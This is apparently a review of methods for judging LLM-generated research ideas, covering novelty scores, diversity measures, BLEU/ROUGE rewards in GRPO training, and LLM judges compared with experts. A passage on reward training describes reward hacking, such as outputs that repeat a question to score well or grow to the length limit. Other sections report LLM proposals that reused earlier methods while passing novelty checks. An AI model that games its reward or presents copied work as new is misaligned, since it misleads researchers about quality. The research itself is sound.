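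Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection*, had GPT-4o-mini turn published ideas into three kinds of variant. They tested how often a standard embedding model ranked the original among the five ideas closest to each variant. For ideas from language-technology papers, it did so for 98 per cent of rephrased ideas and 93 per cent of partial ones, but only 34 per cent of incremental ideas, which add something to the original or combine it with another idea. Training the embedding model on such variants raised the figure for incremental ideas to 41 per cent.

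They also tested a simple rule that calls an idea novel if its cosine similarity to earlier work is below a threshold. On balanced samples of real ideas and generated variants, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, the rule was right 61 per cent of the time for language technology and 49 per cent for marketing. Their own method, which retrieves similar ideas with the trained model and has an LLM compare them, was right about 75 per cent of the time in both fields.

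These tests count every incremental idea as not novel. That suits a trivial extension, but it is questionable for combinations such as Swanson's hypothesis.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for copying in supposedly original ideas. They collected 50 research documents written by LLMs: 36 new proposals, four published examples from an earlier study of idea generation, and ten papers by AI Scientist. Thirteen experts searched for earlier work that used each document's method. A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and a score of 4 meant that much of it came from two or three.

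The researchers then asked each suspected source paper's authors to check the claim of copying. Twelve of the 50 documents, or 24 per cent, still had a score of 4 or 5. Including the cases that no source author had confirmed raises the figure to 36 per cent. The experts were told to look for copying and may have been too ready to find it, but the source authors' checks limit this problem. The experts also had limited time to search and may have missed some sources, which would make these figures too low.

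One proposal, on measuring a language model's uncertainty, used the term "resonance graph" for what an earlier paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix". The rest of the method matched too, so the proposal was lexically but not conceptually novel. It had still passed an automatic check, in which the program behind the proposals searches the literature and has an LLM compare each proposal with the ten most similar papers. This check removes only about 1 per cent of proposals.

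For a controlled test, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals and measured how many of them automatic methods caught:

| Method | Caught |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the source paper | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o, with a literature search | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source paper | 88.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a literature search | 51.3% |
| OpenScholar, a literature search system | 0 of 36 |
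| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker | 0 of 36 |

Both models usually recognised the copying when given the right paper, so most of the difficulty lay in finding that paper. Because every proposal in the test was a copy, the percentages don't measure how often the methods would flag an original idea as copied. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well search better, but with any distance measure, a copied idea will still look new if its source is missing from the comparison.

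### Variety within a set of ideas

Distance can also measure whether a system keeps generating the same idea, by comparing its ideas with each other instead of with prior work. MindFlow's diversity score and the Idea Distinctness Index in *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* are both calculated as one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of ideas. A set of ideas can be diverse without being novel, for instance if it contains 50 well-known ideas from 50 different fields.

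Averages hide duplicates here too. Suppose a system's four outputs are two ideas, each stated twice in the same words. The two pairs of duplicates have a cosine of 1. If the other four pairs have a cosine of 0.40, the average is 0.60 and the diversity, one minus the average, is 0.40. Four different ideas would have the same diversity if every pair had a cosine of 0.60.

Self-BLEU measures variety of wording in a set of texts. It is the average BLEU score of the texts, each scored with all the others as references, so a low value means more variety. In the earlier example about hallucination, the reference and its rewording (candidate B) have a self-BLEU of 0, as if they were entirely different ideas, while the reference and the opposite claim (candidate A) score 0.60.

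Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant's *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2021) distinguishes form diversity (variety in how texts are worded) from content diversity (variety in what they mean). They tested measures on sets of texts whose diversity they had controlled, for example by asking crowd workers to write responses with either similar or different content. People were much better than automatic measures at recognising content diversity. The usual way of making a model's output more varied, adjusting how randomly it picks words, mostly changed form rather than meaning. A system could therefore improve its self-BLEU score without producing a wider range of ideas.

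Counting distinct ideas is more informative than averaging if the program can detect duplicates. Embedding deduplication keeps an idea only if its cosine similarity to every idea already kept is below a threshold. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 4,000 short seed ideas on each research topic. According to Gupta and Pruthi, who reused the program, only about 200 per topic remained after deduplication.

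Gupta and Pruthi generated 500 seed ideas per topic to save money and were left with 138 distinct ones. The other study generated eight times as many seeds but got only about one and a half times as many distinct ideas. The ratio is approximate because the two studies used different topics, but generating more ideas from the same instructions clearly has diminishing returns, since it mainly produces repeats.

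The count of 200 depends on the embedding model and the threshold. A stricter definition of a duplicate would leave more ideas. Deduplication can also make both of the mistakes that affect novelty scores. It may merge two proposals that share a topic but use different mechanisms, or keep two versions of one mechanism if their wording differs enough.

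## What happens when a model is trained to raise its overlap with a reference?

Researchers can use these scores to train a model as well as to judge the ideas it has already written. In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, a program gives it a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more likely. The reward can be any number that a program can compute, including a BLEU score.

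### From a score to a reward

Most recent experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). As *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) explains, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards + δ)

Here δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes tokens more likely if they come from answers with positive advantages and less likely if they come from answers with negative advantages. A separate penalty grows as the model moves away from a frozen copy of its starting version.

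If the three candidates from the earlier example about hallucination form a group and ROUGE-L is the reward, the opposite claim gets 0.89, the restatement 0 and the different idea 0.11. Their advantages are about 1.41, -0.84 and -0.57, so training pushes the model towards the sentence that reverses the reference's claim and away from the other two, most strongly from the faithful restatement.

The advantages depend only on the relative sizes of the rewards within a group, so rewards of 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17 give practically the same advantages as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If a group's answers overlap with the reference about equally, and the small differences come from length or stock phrases, those differences still affect training as strongly as large ones would.

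GRPO also relies on comparing individual answers to the same prompt, which is what overlap scores do worst. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) notes that ROUGE correlates well with human judgments of whole summarisation systems. But in a test on 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, ROUGE could hardly identify the individual summaries that people liked.

Training can also exploit flaws in a metric that hardly matter when comparing ordinary systems. Krishna and colleagues got a respectable ROUGE-L score by copying a question five times. No serious question-answering system does that, but a model trained on ROUGE-L could learn to produce such outputs because they score well. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without getting better at the task.

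*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the result of training falls further from the ideal as the reward's error grows and as the penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens. Combining several rewards helps, but not against errors they share. BLEU and ROUGE share many errors, so combining them would offer limited protection.

### Summaries trained on ROUGE

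*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) compared versions of a summarization model on news stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The version trained only to raise ROUGE had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but people rated its summaries the least readable. They scored summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written them. This version's most common fault was short, cut-off sentences towards the end of its summaries.

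Another version combined the ROUGE reward with ordinary training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of the reference summaries. It had the best ratings for readability and relevance, and a higher ROUGE score than ordinary training alone. So the ROUGE reward helped as long as something else kept the sentences well formed.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) replaced ROUGE with a reward learned from people's preferences. People chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and a reward model learned from these choices to score a summary by how likely people were to prefer it. Reinforcement learning then trained the summariser to raise that score. The score doesn't depend on resemblance to a reference, so a good summary with unusual content can still earn a high one.

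A ROUGE reward can still be better than none. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) used three language models to compare explanations written by models trained in different ways. The ROUGE-trained model had an Elo rating of 1507, compared with 1467 for the baseline and 1554 for a model rewarded for similarity of meaning. These ratings imply that the ROUGE-trained model would beat the baseline about 56 per cent of the time and lose to the model rewarded for similarity of meaning about 57 per cent of the time.

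### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

The best case for using overlap as a reward comes from Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, who trained models to follow general instructions. They first checked whether BLEU could pick the answers people prefer. They took about 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers, and had other language models write references. With five references, BLEU's choice matched the users' 74.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.7 per cent for a learned reward model and 65.1 per cent for always choosing the longer answer.

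They then used GRPO to train three models on 5,000 prompts with one reference each. People had written nearly half of the references in the larger pool from which these prompts came, and language models had written the rest. The researchers selected the prompts on which a model's first attempts had the lowest BLEU. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, graded by GPT-4.1-mini:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
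|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU as reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Learned reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitating the references for as many steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own instruction-tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

BLEU came close to the learned reward model on two of the three models and slightly beat it on Llama. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5 per cent of pairs. The other did so in 52.5 per cent, and so preferred the other model's answer in nearly half.

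This is a success for BLEU, but training models simply to imitate the same references worked about as well or better, so the quality of the references probably explains much of the gain. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.3 when trained with the original references. With references by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to be very long, it scored only 34.6, about where it started.

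Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, found much less benefit, although the two papers share an author. They trained models to write long answers, using either an overlap score or a learned score as the reward. PrefBERT, their own learned score, compares an answer with a reference but has been trained on quality ratings. The other learned reward reads no reference. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with ratings from 1 to 5:

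| Reward | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Learned reward without references | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

GPT-4 rated the model lower after training with either overlap reward. The drop was larger for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and to 2.47 with BERTScore. The human raters, four of the paper's authors, saw little change in the larger model, but they did notice generic answers. When a prompt asked for a list of AI technologies sorted into categories, the models trained on overlap often just defined each technology.

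The last row shows that learned rewards can fail too. That model's answers grew until they reached the length limit, and GPT-4 rated them highly but the human raters did not.

The two studies may disagree because their models started with different abilities. Chang and colleagues began with models that had little or no training in following instructions. One of these responded to a request for headlines about bio-energy with a programming exercise about fruit. Rewarding overlap with any decent answer would teach such a model to stay on the subject. Li and colleagues began with models that could already stay on the subject, so an overlap reward had less to teach them. But the studies also used different prompts and references, so this explanation is uncertain.

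### Why the result may not carry over to ideas

On the creative part of one benchmark, Chang and colleagues found that the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7, almost the same as the 67.2 of the model trained with a learned reward. However, each model wrote only one answer per prompt, always choosing the most likely next word, and the researchers didn't measure diversity. The result shows that a single creative answer can remain good after training on BLEU, but it doesn't show how many different answers the model can still produce.

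Training a model to match a reference can reduce the diversity of its ideas even if the program identifies matching ideas perfectly. Suppose a research problem could lead to 46 good ideas. One of them has a 10 per cent chance of being the held-out paper's idea, and each of the other 45 has a 2 per cent chance. A model that proposes ideas in those proportions matches the paper 2.8 per cent of the time (0.1² + 45 × 0.02²). A model that always proposes the most likely idea matches it 10 per cent of the time, so it earns a higher reward even though it never proposes the other 45. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this effect but doesn't reverse it.

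### Training on papers that came later

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, trained models to anticipate later research. Their Future Alignment Score (FAS) compares a proposal with papers published after a cutoff date. A program retrieves the ten of those papers whose embeddings are most similar to the proposal's, and GPT-4.1-mini rates how well the proposal aligns with each. The score is the highest rating.

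They used FAS only for evaluation, not as a reward. A language model turned machine learning papers from 2024 into proposals, with reasoning steps that led from earlier work to the new idea, and they trained the models to imitate these texts. On 819 test cases based on 2025 papers, the average FAS rose from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100 for Qwen2.5-14B, and by about 3 points for two smaller models.

Graduate students with reviewing experience also compared proposals, with three judging each pair. They preferred the trained Qwen model's proposals to the untrained model's more often than the reverse on soundness, excitement and overall quality. The trained model's proposals won 25 comparisons against proposals derived from real papers, lost 25 and tied 10. The students' judgments are better evidence of quality than the rise in FAS, because the students weren't judging resemblance to later papers.

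Neither the students nor the LLM judge in a further test rated novelty, and the main results include no measure of diversity. One component of FAS covers a proposal's "novelty claims", but it measures how closely those claims match later papers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model optimised only for FAS would tend towards mainstream research, and they recommend adding an objective for novelty or diversity.

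They also had a coding agent carry out two of the proposals. One was a method for choosing between reasoning strategies, with a reported gain of 4.17 per cent on a mathematics test. It got 50 answers out of 100 right, compared with 48 for the comparison method, but used about 14 model calls per problem instead of 5. On a test of logical reasoning, it scored 88 per cent and the comparison method scored 92.

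### Resemblance as part of the reward

*IdeaScientist*, by contrast, describes a system that includes resemblance to a real paper in the reward itself. It uses three agents, which find a gap in earlier work, develop a solution and write the proposal. Each agent learns by GRPO from this reward:

reward = 0.85 × g × (quality + agreement + citations) ÷ 3 + 0.15 × rule-following

*Quality* is the rating an LLM gives the text without seeing a reference. *Agreement* measures how closely the text's research decisions match those of the held-out paper, and *citations* measures the overlap between their lists of cited papers. The factor *g* is 0 if the text fails certain basic checks and 1 otherwise.

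Agreement and citations together contribute up to 57 per cent of the reward. Suppose one proposal gets 0.9 for quality but only 0.2 for agreement and 0.1 for citations, because it takes a different approach from the paper. Its average is 0.4, so it gets a lower reward than a mediocre proposal with 0.6 for all three.

Training raised each agent's reward by about 10 points out of 100, but the finished proposals improved much less. Their average novelty score rose from 66.9 to 68.8 and their quality score from 80.0 to 80.4. Qwen3.6-27B, the same model the researchers had trained, assigned these scores. In a human comparison on 50 papers, the trained version won more often than the untrained one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

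So a reward based partly on resemblance to a reference did not reduce measured novelty here. This may be because the system searches other fields for solutions both before and after training. In a separate test, searching other fields instead of only the problem's own field raised novelty within that field from 36.3 to 67.0, a far larger change than training produced. The main results don't include a measure of how varied the trained system's ideas are.

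A reward can also compare a text with a whole collection of proposals. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a model reads the title of a grant from the US National Institutes of Health and writes an abstract. A second model learns to distinguish real grant abstracts from generated ones, and the first model's reward depends on how real its abstract seems to the second. An abstract can therefore propose a different method from the original without losing reward, but a sound proposal could still score low if it is unlike most real grants.

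### Rewards without a reference paper

Some idea generators are trained without a reward for resembling a specific paper. *TIGER* (2026) rewards ideas that suit a particular researcher's taste and penalizes ideas that largely repeat existing work. A model rewrites each idea in neutral language before it is scored for taste, so that persuasive wording alone doesn't raise the reward.

The system in *MindFlow* is trained on an LLM's ranking of the ideas the system generates for the same topic. *MindFlow* measures closeness to an expert's proposal only after training, using the closest match among several ideas. MindFlow scored 0.665 on this measure and AI Scientist 0.663, but their diversity scores were 0.322 and 0.167. A reward based only on the closest match would be almost equal for the two systems, although MindFlow's ideas are much more varied.

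## Do language-model judges and expert reviewers do better?

Like MindFlow, many of the systems and studies described so far rely on LLM judges. A judge doesn't need a held-out paper, so it can give a high score to an idea that nobody expected. Researchers can check its scores against experts' opinions, and they can check those opinions by having somebody do the research.

The alternatives to an overlap score differ in what they compare, and therefore in what they miss:

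| Method | Inputs | Cost per idea | What it can detect | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge alone | The idea and a rubric | One model call | Vague or inconsistent arguments | It can't look up earlier work |
| LLM judge with retrieved papers | The idea and perhaps 10 to 25 earlier papers | A search and several model calls | Overlap with those papers | A copied idea looks new if the search misses its source |
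| Part-by-part matching | Summaries of two ideas | A few model calls per pair | A shared problem with a different approach, or the reverse | It measures likeness, which may have little to do with quality |
| Blind expert comparison | Two or more ideas | Expert reading time | Merit and novelty, as far as the experts know the field | Experts often disagree |
| Carrying out the idea | The idea and a working experiment | Often weeks of work | Whether the idea works | A poor experiment can make a good idea look bad |

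### Giving the judge papers to read

A judge that sees only the idea has to rely on whatever it remembers from training to decide whether the idea is new. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, describe a system that looks for relevant papers first:

1. It searches by keyword and with the full text of the idea.
2. It keeps the 100 papers whose embeddings are closest to the idea's.
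3. An LLM ranks these by whether they share the idea's application, purpose, mechanism and evaluation, and the system keeps the top ten.
4. An LLM compares the idea with those ten papers, with 15 expert-labelled examples as a guide, and declares it novel or not novel.

Any of the first three steps can miss the one paper that would show an idea isn't new. The older check in AI Scientist relies on keywords and treats an idea as novel if the LLM reaches no decision. Shahid and colleagues cite an independent evaluation in which this check accepted micro-batching, a well-established way of training neural networks, as novel.

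The verdict also depends on the definition of novelty. Here, an idea is novel if its purpose, mechanism or evaluation differs from those of every retrieved paper, if it combines them in a new way, or if it applies them in a new area. Repeating the fish oil trial but measuring attacks differently could therefore count as novel.

LLM judges may agree more closely with human raters when the question is narrower. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), three doctoral students and an LLM judge rated the same 20 generated ideas. The Spearman correlation between the judge's ratings and the students' average was 0.680 for novelty relative to the eight papers the generator had read, 0.504 for novelty relative to a wider web search, and 0.307 for quality. With 20 ideas, the 95 per cent interval around 0.504 runs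 from roughly 0.1 to 0.8, so even the order of the three correlations is uncertain.

### When judges and experts disagree

Schopf and Färber tested judges that could compare each idea with related papers. Their benchmark, RINoBench, contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, each condensed by an LLM into a short description. The target score, from 1 to 5, comes from the average of the reviewers' novelty ratings, and they kept only papers whose reviewers roughly agreed. The judge reads the idea and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, then gives a score and a justification.

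GPT-5 did best of the seven models, with an average F1 of 17.2 out of 100 across the five possible scores. None of the models gave the correct score of 1 to any of the 15 test ideas that reviewers had considered not novel. GPT-5's average error was 0.93 points, worse than the 0.86 a judge would get by answering 3 every time.

The justifications looked much better. By the benchmark's measure, GPT-5 recovered 90 per cent of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86 per cent of their points about what was new. This measure is generous because it divides the number of the model's statements that agree with the reviewers by the number of points the reviewers made. If the reviewers made two points and the model stated only the first, but in two ways, it would score 100 per cent. A judge can also find the right arguments but give them the wrong weight.

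Some of the mismatch may come from the target scores. ICLR reviewers rated "novelty and significance" together, with access to the whole paper, and Liu and Zhai found that their ratings correlated closely with acceptance.

Language-model judges and experts had opposite preferences in a study of research questions, *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026). The researchers chose questions because they are easier to compare than full proposals, which also commit to a method. Language models reconstructed the questions behind 746 computer science papers. For each paper, other models then read influential papers it had cited and wrote five questions of their own.

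For 50 of the questions, two experts compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing which was which. They chose the less obvious of the two. The table also shows the preferences of two LLM judges:

| Evaluator | Preferred the generated question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
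| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The judges' preference for generated questions is less striking because a generated question won if any of the five scored higher than the authors' question. If all six questions were equally good and a judge scored them at random without ties, a generated question would come first five times out of six, or 83 per cent. This can't explain why the experts leaned towards the authors' questions. Expert 1 preferred the authors' questions by 39 wins to 7, which is far too strong a preference to be chance, but Expert 2's 28 to 19 could be chance.

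The two experts gave the same answer in 60 per cent of cases, but they would have agreed in about 49 per cent by chance, given how often each chose each answer. The study is therefore stronger evidence about the evaluators' general leanings than about which question was better in any one case.

The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and amounted to small changes to one of the background papers. Gemini's ratings were similar when the researchers had it score narrowness directly, on a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 means closely tied to one source. The authors' questions averaged 0.47, while GPT-5.5's averaged 1.35, even counting only the least narrow of each five. So Gemini could detect narrowness, but narrowness seems to have had little effect on its ratings of non-obviousness.

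A novelty score based on embedding distance would have favoured GPT-5.5's questions, which the experts considered narrow. The authors' questions were slightly closer to the background papers, with a cosine similarity of 0.612 against 0.590 for GPT-5.5's when there was one background paper.

### When judges and experts agree

The evidence in *InsightPro*, from December 2026, is more favourable. Three experts scored 72 ideas, one from each of six systems in each of 12 research areas, on novelty, importance, soundness and three other qualities. Averaged over the six qualities, the correlation was 0.57 between experts and 0.59 between GPT-6 Astra and the experts. GPT-6 Astra's correlation with the experts was at least as high as the correlation between experts on every quality except soundness.

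*IdeaScientist* reports a similar result for the quality of 50 proposals from nine systems. The two experts' ratings correlated at 0.56 with each other, and those of the three best LLM judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average.

These figures don't quite put the judges level with the experts. An average of two people's ratings is easier to predict than one person's, because some of their individual quirks cancel out. If two experts have a correlation of r and their errors are independent, a third expert of the same quality would have this correlation with their average:

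r ÷ √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

For r = 0.56, the result is 0.63, so the best judge in *IdeaScientist*, at 0.59, was slightly worse than a third expert would probably have been. The difference and the samples are both small. With 72 ideas, the 95 per cent interval around a single correlation of 0.59 runs from about 0.42 to 0.72.

A judge can also agree with experts because both respond to the same superficial features. *InsightPro* provides a useful test of this because its system first writes each idea on a short card, then expands it into a longer plan without changing the core idea. For the multi-agent version of the system, the judges' average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5 after this expansion, and novelty relative to the literature rose from 58.6 to 61.3 out of 100. This 2.7-point gain in novelty is larger than the short cards' 1.7-point lead over the strongest competing system.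 The core idea stayed the same, so it can't explain any of the increase, but the extra detail may not explain all of it because the judges also received newly retrieved papers for the longer versions.

### Why the studies disagree

One possible explanation is that judges have improved. In *InsightPro*, the correlation with experts rose from 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra. The strongest model that Schopf and Färber tested was GPT-5, from 2025.

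However, newer models don't always judge better. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between the two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

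The studies also measure agreement differently. A constant error does not affect correlation. If experts rate four ideas 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect even though every score the judge gives is one point too high. A correlation of 0.59 in one study therefore does not contradict poor accuracy on RINoBench.

Neither the *InsightPro* comparison nor the *IdeaScientist* test could show whether a judge overrates generated ideas compared with human ones, because GPT-6 Astra generated all 72 ideas in the first and automated systems produced the 50 proposals in the second. Suppose experts rate three generated ideas 3, 4 and 5 and a human idea 6, while a judge rates the generated ideas 5, 6 and 7 and the human idea 6. The judge ranks the generated ideas in the same order as the experts but puts one of them above the human idea, which the experts rated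 highest.

This could reconcile the favourable results with those of Sinhahajari and colleagues, who did compare generated work with human work. Ideation Arena also compared generated proposals only with each other, and its best LLM judge agreed with experts 72.56 per cent of the time. On current evidence, LLM judges are more useful for ranking similar systems' ideas than for deciding whether a generated idea is more novel than a researcher's. A study could test this explanation directly by having the same experts and LLM judges rate generated and human ideas in the same format, without best-of-five selection.

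### Matching two ideas part by part

An LLM can also compare two ideas without judging whether either is good. LACER gives a single score for how similar two abstracts are. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the parts of two ideas separately and gives more weight to rare matches.

In one study, models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote research proposals, which were compared with papers from 2026 in four areas of computer science. An LLM reduced each abstract to five slots: contribution type, problem, motivation, proposed approach and research plan. It left out results and any names the researchers invented for their own work. Another LLM then judged whether two summaries were substantially the same in each slot.

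Two unrelated papers can easily both present a new method, so a match on contribution type means little. To measure how little, the researchers compare each 2026 paper with the five most similar other papers from that year. If p is the share of papers that find a match on a slot, the slot's weight is

w = −log₂ p

In the area of automated research, p is 0.19 for the problem and 0.03 for the research plan. For contribution type, the published totals imply about 0.95. With only these three slots, the weights would be:

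| Slot | Share of papers with a match (p) | Weight (w) | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution type | 0.95 | 0.07 | 1% |
| Problem | 0.19 | 2.40 | 32% |
| Research plan | 0.03 | 5.06 | 67% |

Suppose a paper presents a method for making research agents check their own hypotheses, and tests it by planting false findings in the agents' data. A proposal for an unrelated method matches only on contribution type and scores 0.01. A proposal for another method of checking hypotheses, with a different test, matches on contribution type and problem and scores 0.33. A proposal for a dataset on a different problem, with the same planted findings as its test, matches only on the plan and scores 0.67. With equal weights, the three proposals would score 0.33, 0.67 and 0.33.

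FacetScore's plain average hardly penalised a different mechanism, and the weighting corrects this. With all five slots, a proposal that matched on type, problem and motivation but not on approach or plan would score 0.29 instead of 0.60. But a rare match isn't necessarily an important one. Many researchers would say the second proposal above is closer to the paper than the third, because it at least tackles the same problem.

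The judge is also less reliable on research plans, the part of an idea that matters most in this area. On 40 pairs, it agreed with the majority of three annotators 87.5 per cent of the time about problems and approaches, but only 72.5 per cent of the time about research plans.

Another weakness is that the published score combines matches from the five proposals nearest to a paper. One proposal can match the paper's problem and another its plan, so the paper can count as fully matched even if no single proposal contains its idea. BLEU has a similar flaw when it uses multiple references.

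Comparing a proposal with a paper part by part is most informative when the results for each part are kept separate. For example, some models are built from many specialised components, called experts, which can be slow to load. The method in one 2026 paper trains the model to favor experts it has used recently. One generated proposal has the same problem and motivation, but it leaves the model unchanged and predicts which experts to load in advance. A second proposal also trains the model to reuse experts, so it matches the paper's approach too. A single similarity score would not show where the first proposal differs from the paper.

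On average, the more than 90,000 proposals scored 18 per cent as high on idea matching as the 2026 papers did when compared with each other. In a slot-by-slot analysis of two of the six models, proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations far more often than their approaches and plans.

Zhong and colleagues say that the score measures how well models anticipate a community's choices, and that a high score doesn't by itself imply high quality. Of the six models they tested, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but had the lowest overall rating from expert reviewers, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and had the highest rating, 46.9.

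### How reliable are the experts?

Those ratings came from 11 reviewers, who read 192 documents without knowing their sources. Half were proposals and half were papers from 2026, each presented as a title, an abstract and a structured summary. The proposals averaged 38.5 overall and the papers 49.5. The gap was widest for expected success, at 50.4 for the proposals and 70.7 for the papers.

That gap probably overstates the difference between the ideas. A published abstract often reports that the method worked, which a proposal can't do. Hiding the sources was also only partly effective. Reviewers labelled the proposals as AI-generated 86 per cent of the time and the human papers 39 per cent of the time, and these suspicions may have influenced their ratings.

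Experts disagree even when they work from the same papers. Two researchers on Shahid and colleagues' team labelled 51 ideas as novel or not novel, using only a fixed set of papers for each. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68. They disagreed on eight ideas. In four cases, one researcher had overlooked something in a paper, and in two they differed over whether a subtle contribution was enough to make an idea novel. In an earlier round, which had three categories and allowed outside knowledge, kappa was 0.64. The two rounds used mostly different ideas, so the small improvement may not come from the stricter rules.

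Adding reviewers reduces the effect of oversights and individual tastes. If two experts' scores have a correlation of 0.57, as in *InsightPro*, the average scores of two separate panels of three would have a correlation of about 0.80. But a larger panel can't correct a bias that all its members share, such as favoring proposals that sound more original than they are.

### Carrying out the ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* is the best-known expert review of generated ideas. They asked 49 researchers in language technology to write one idea each, and used their Claude-based system to generate ideas on the same seven topics. An LLM rewrote all the ideas in a common style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing who or what had written them.

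Reviewers gave the human ideas an average of 4.84 out of 10 for novelty and the generated ideas 5.64. A second set of generated ideas, which a researcher picked from the system's output, averaged 5.81. Reviewers rated the generated ideas slightly lower than the human ones for feasibility. Most of the human writers came up with their ideas on the spot, so these may not have been their best.

Agreement was low here as well. The researchers split the reviewers into two halves and checked whether the second half also gave high and low ratings to the ideas the first half had rated highest and lowest. The two halves agreed 56.1 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The best LLM judge reached 53.3 per cent.

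For a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by people and some generated by a language model. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

The scores of the generated ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The generated ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Reviewers of a finished paper can see weak results and missing comparisons, so both groups' scores were likely to fall somewhat. The larger drop for the generated ideas suggests that they had more problems that were hard to see in the proposals.

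The follow-up study took at least 4,300 hours of expert work for 43 ideas. The results also depend on the skill of whoever carries out each idea. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but a single project may fail more because of its execution than its idea. A successful experiment doesn't show whether the idea was new either, because an idea copied from an earlier paper can work just as well.
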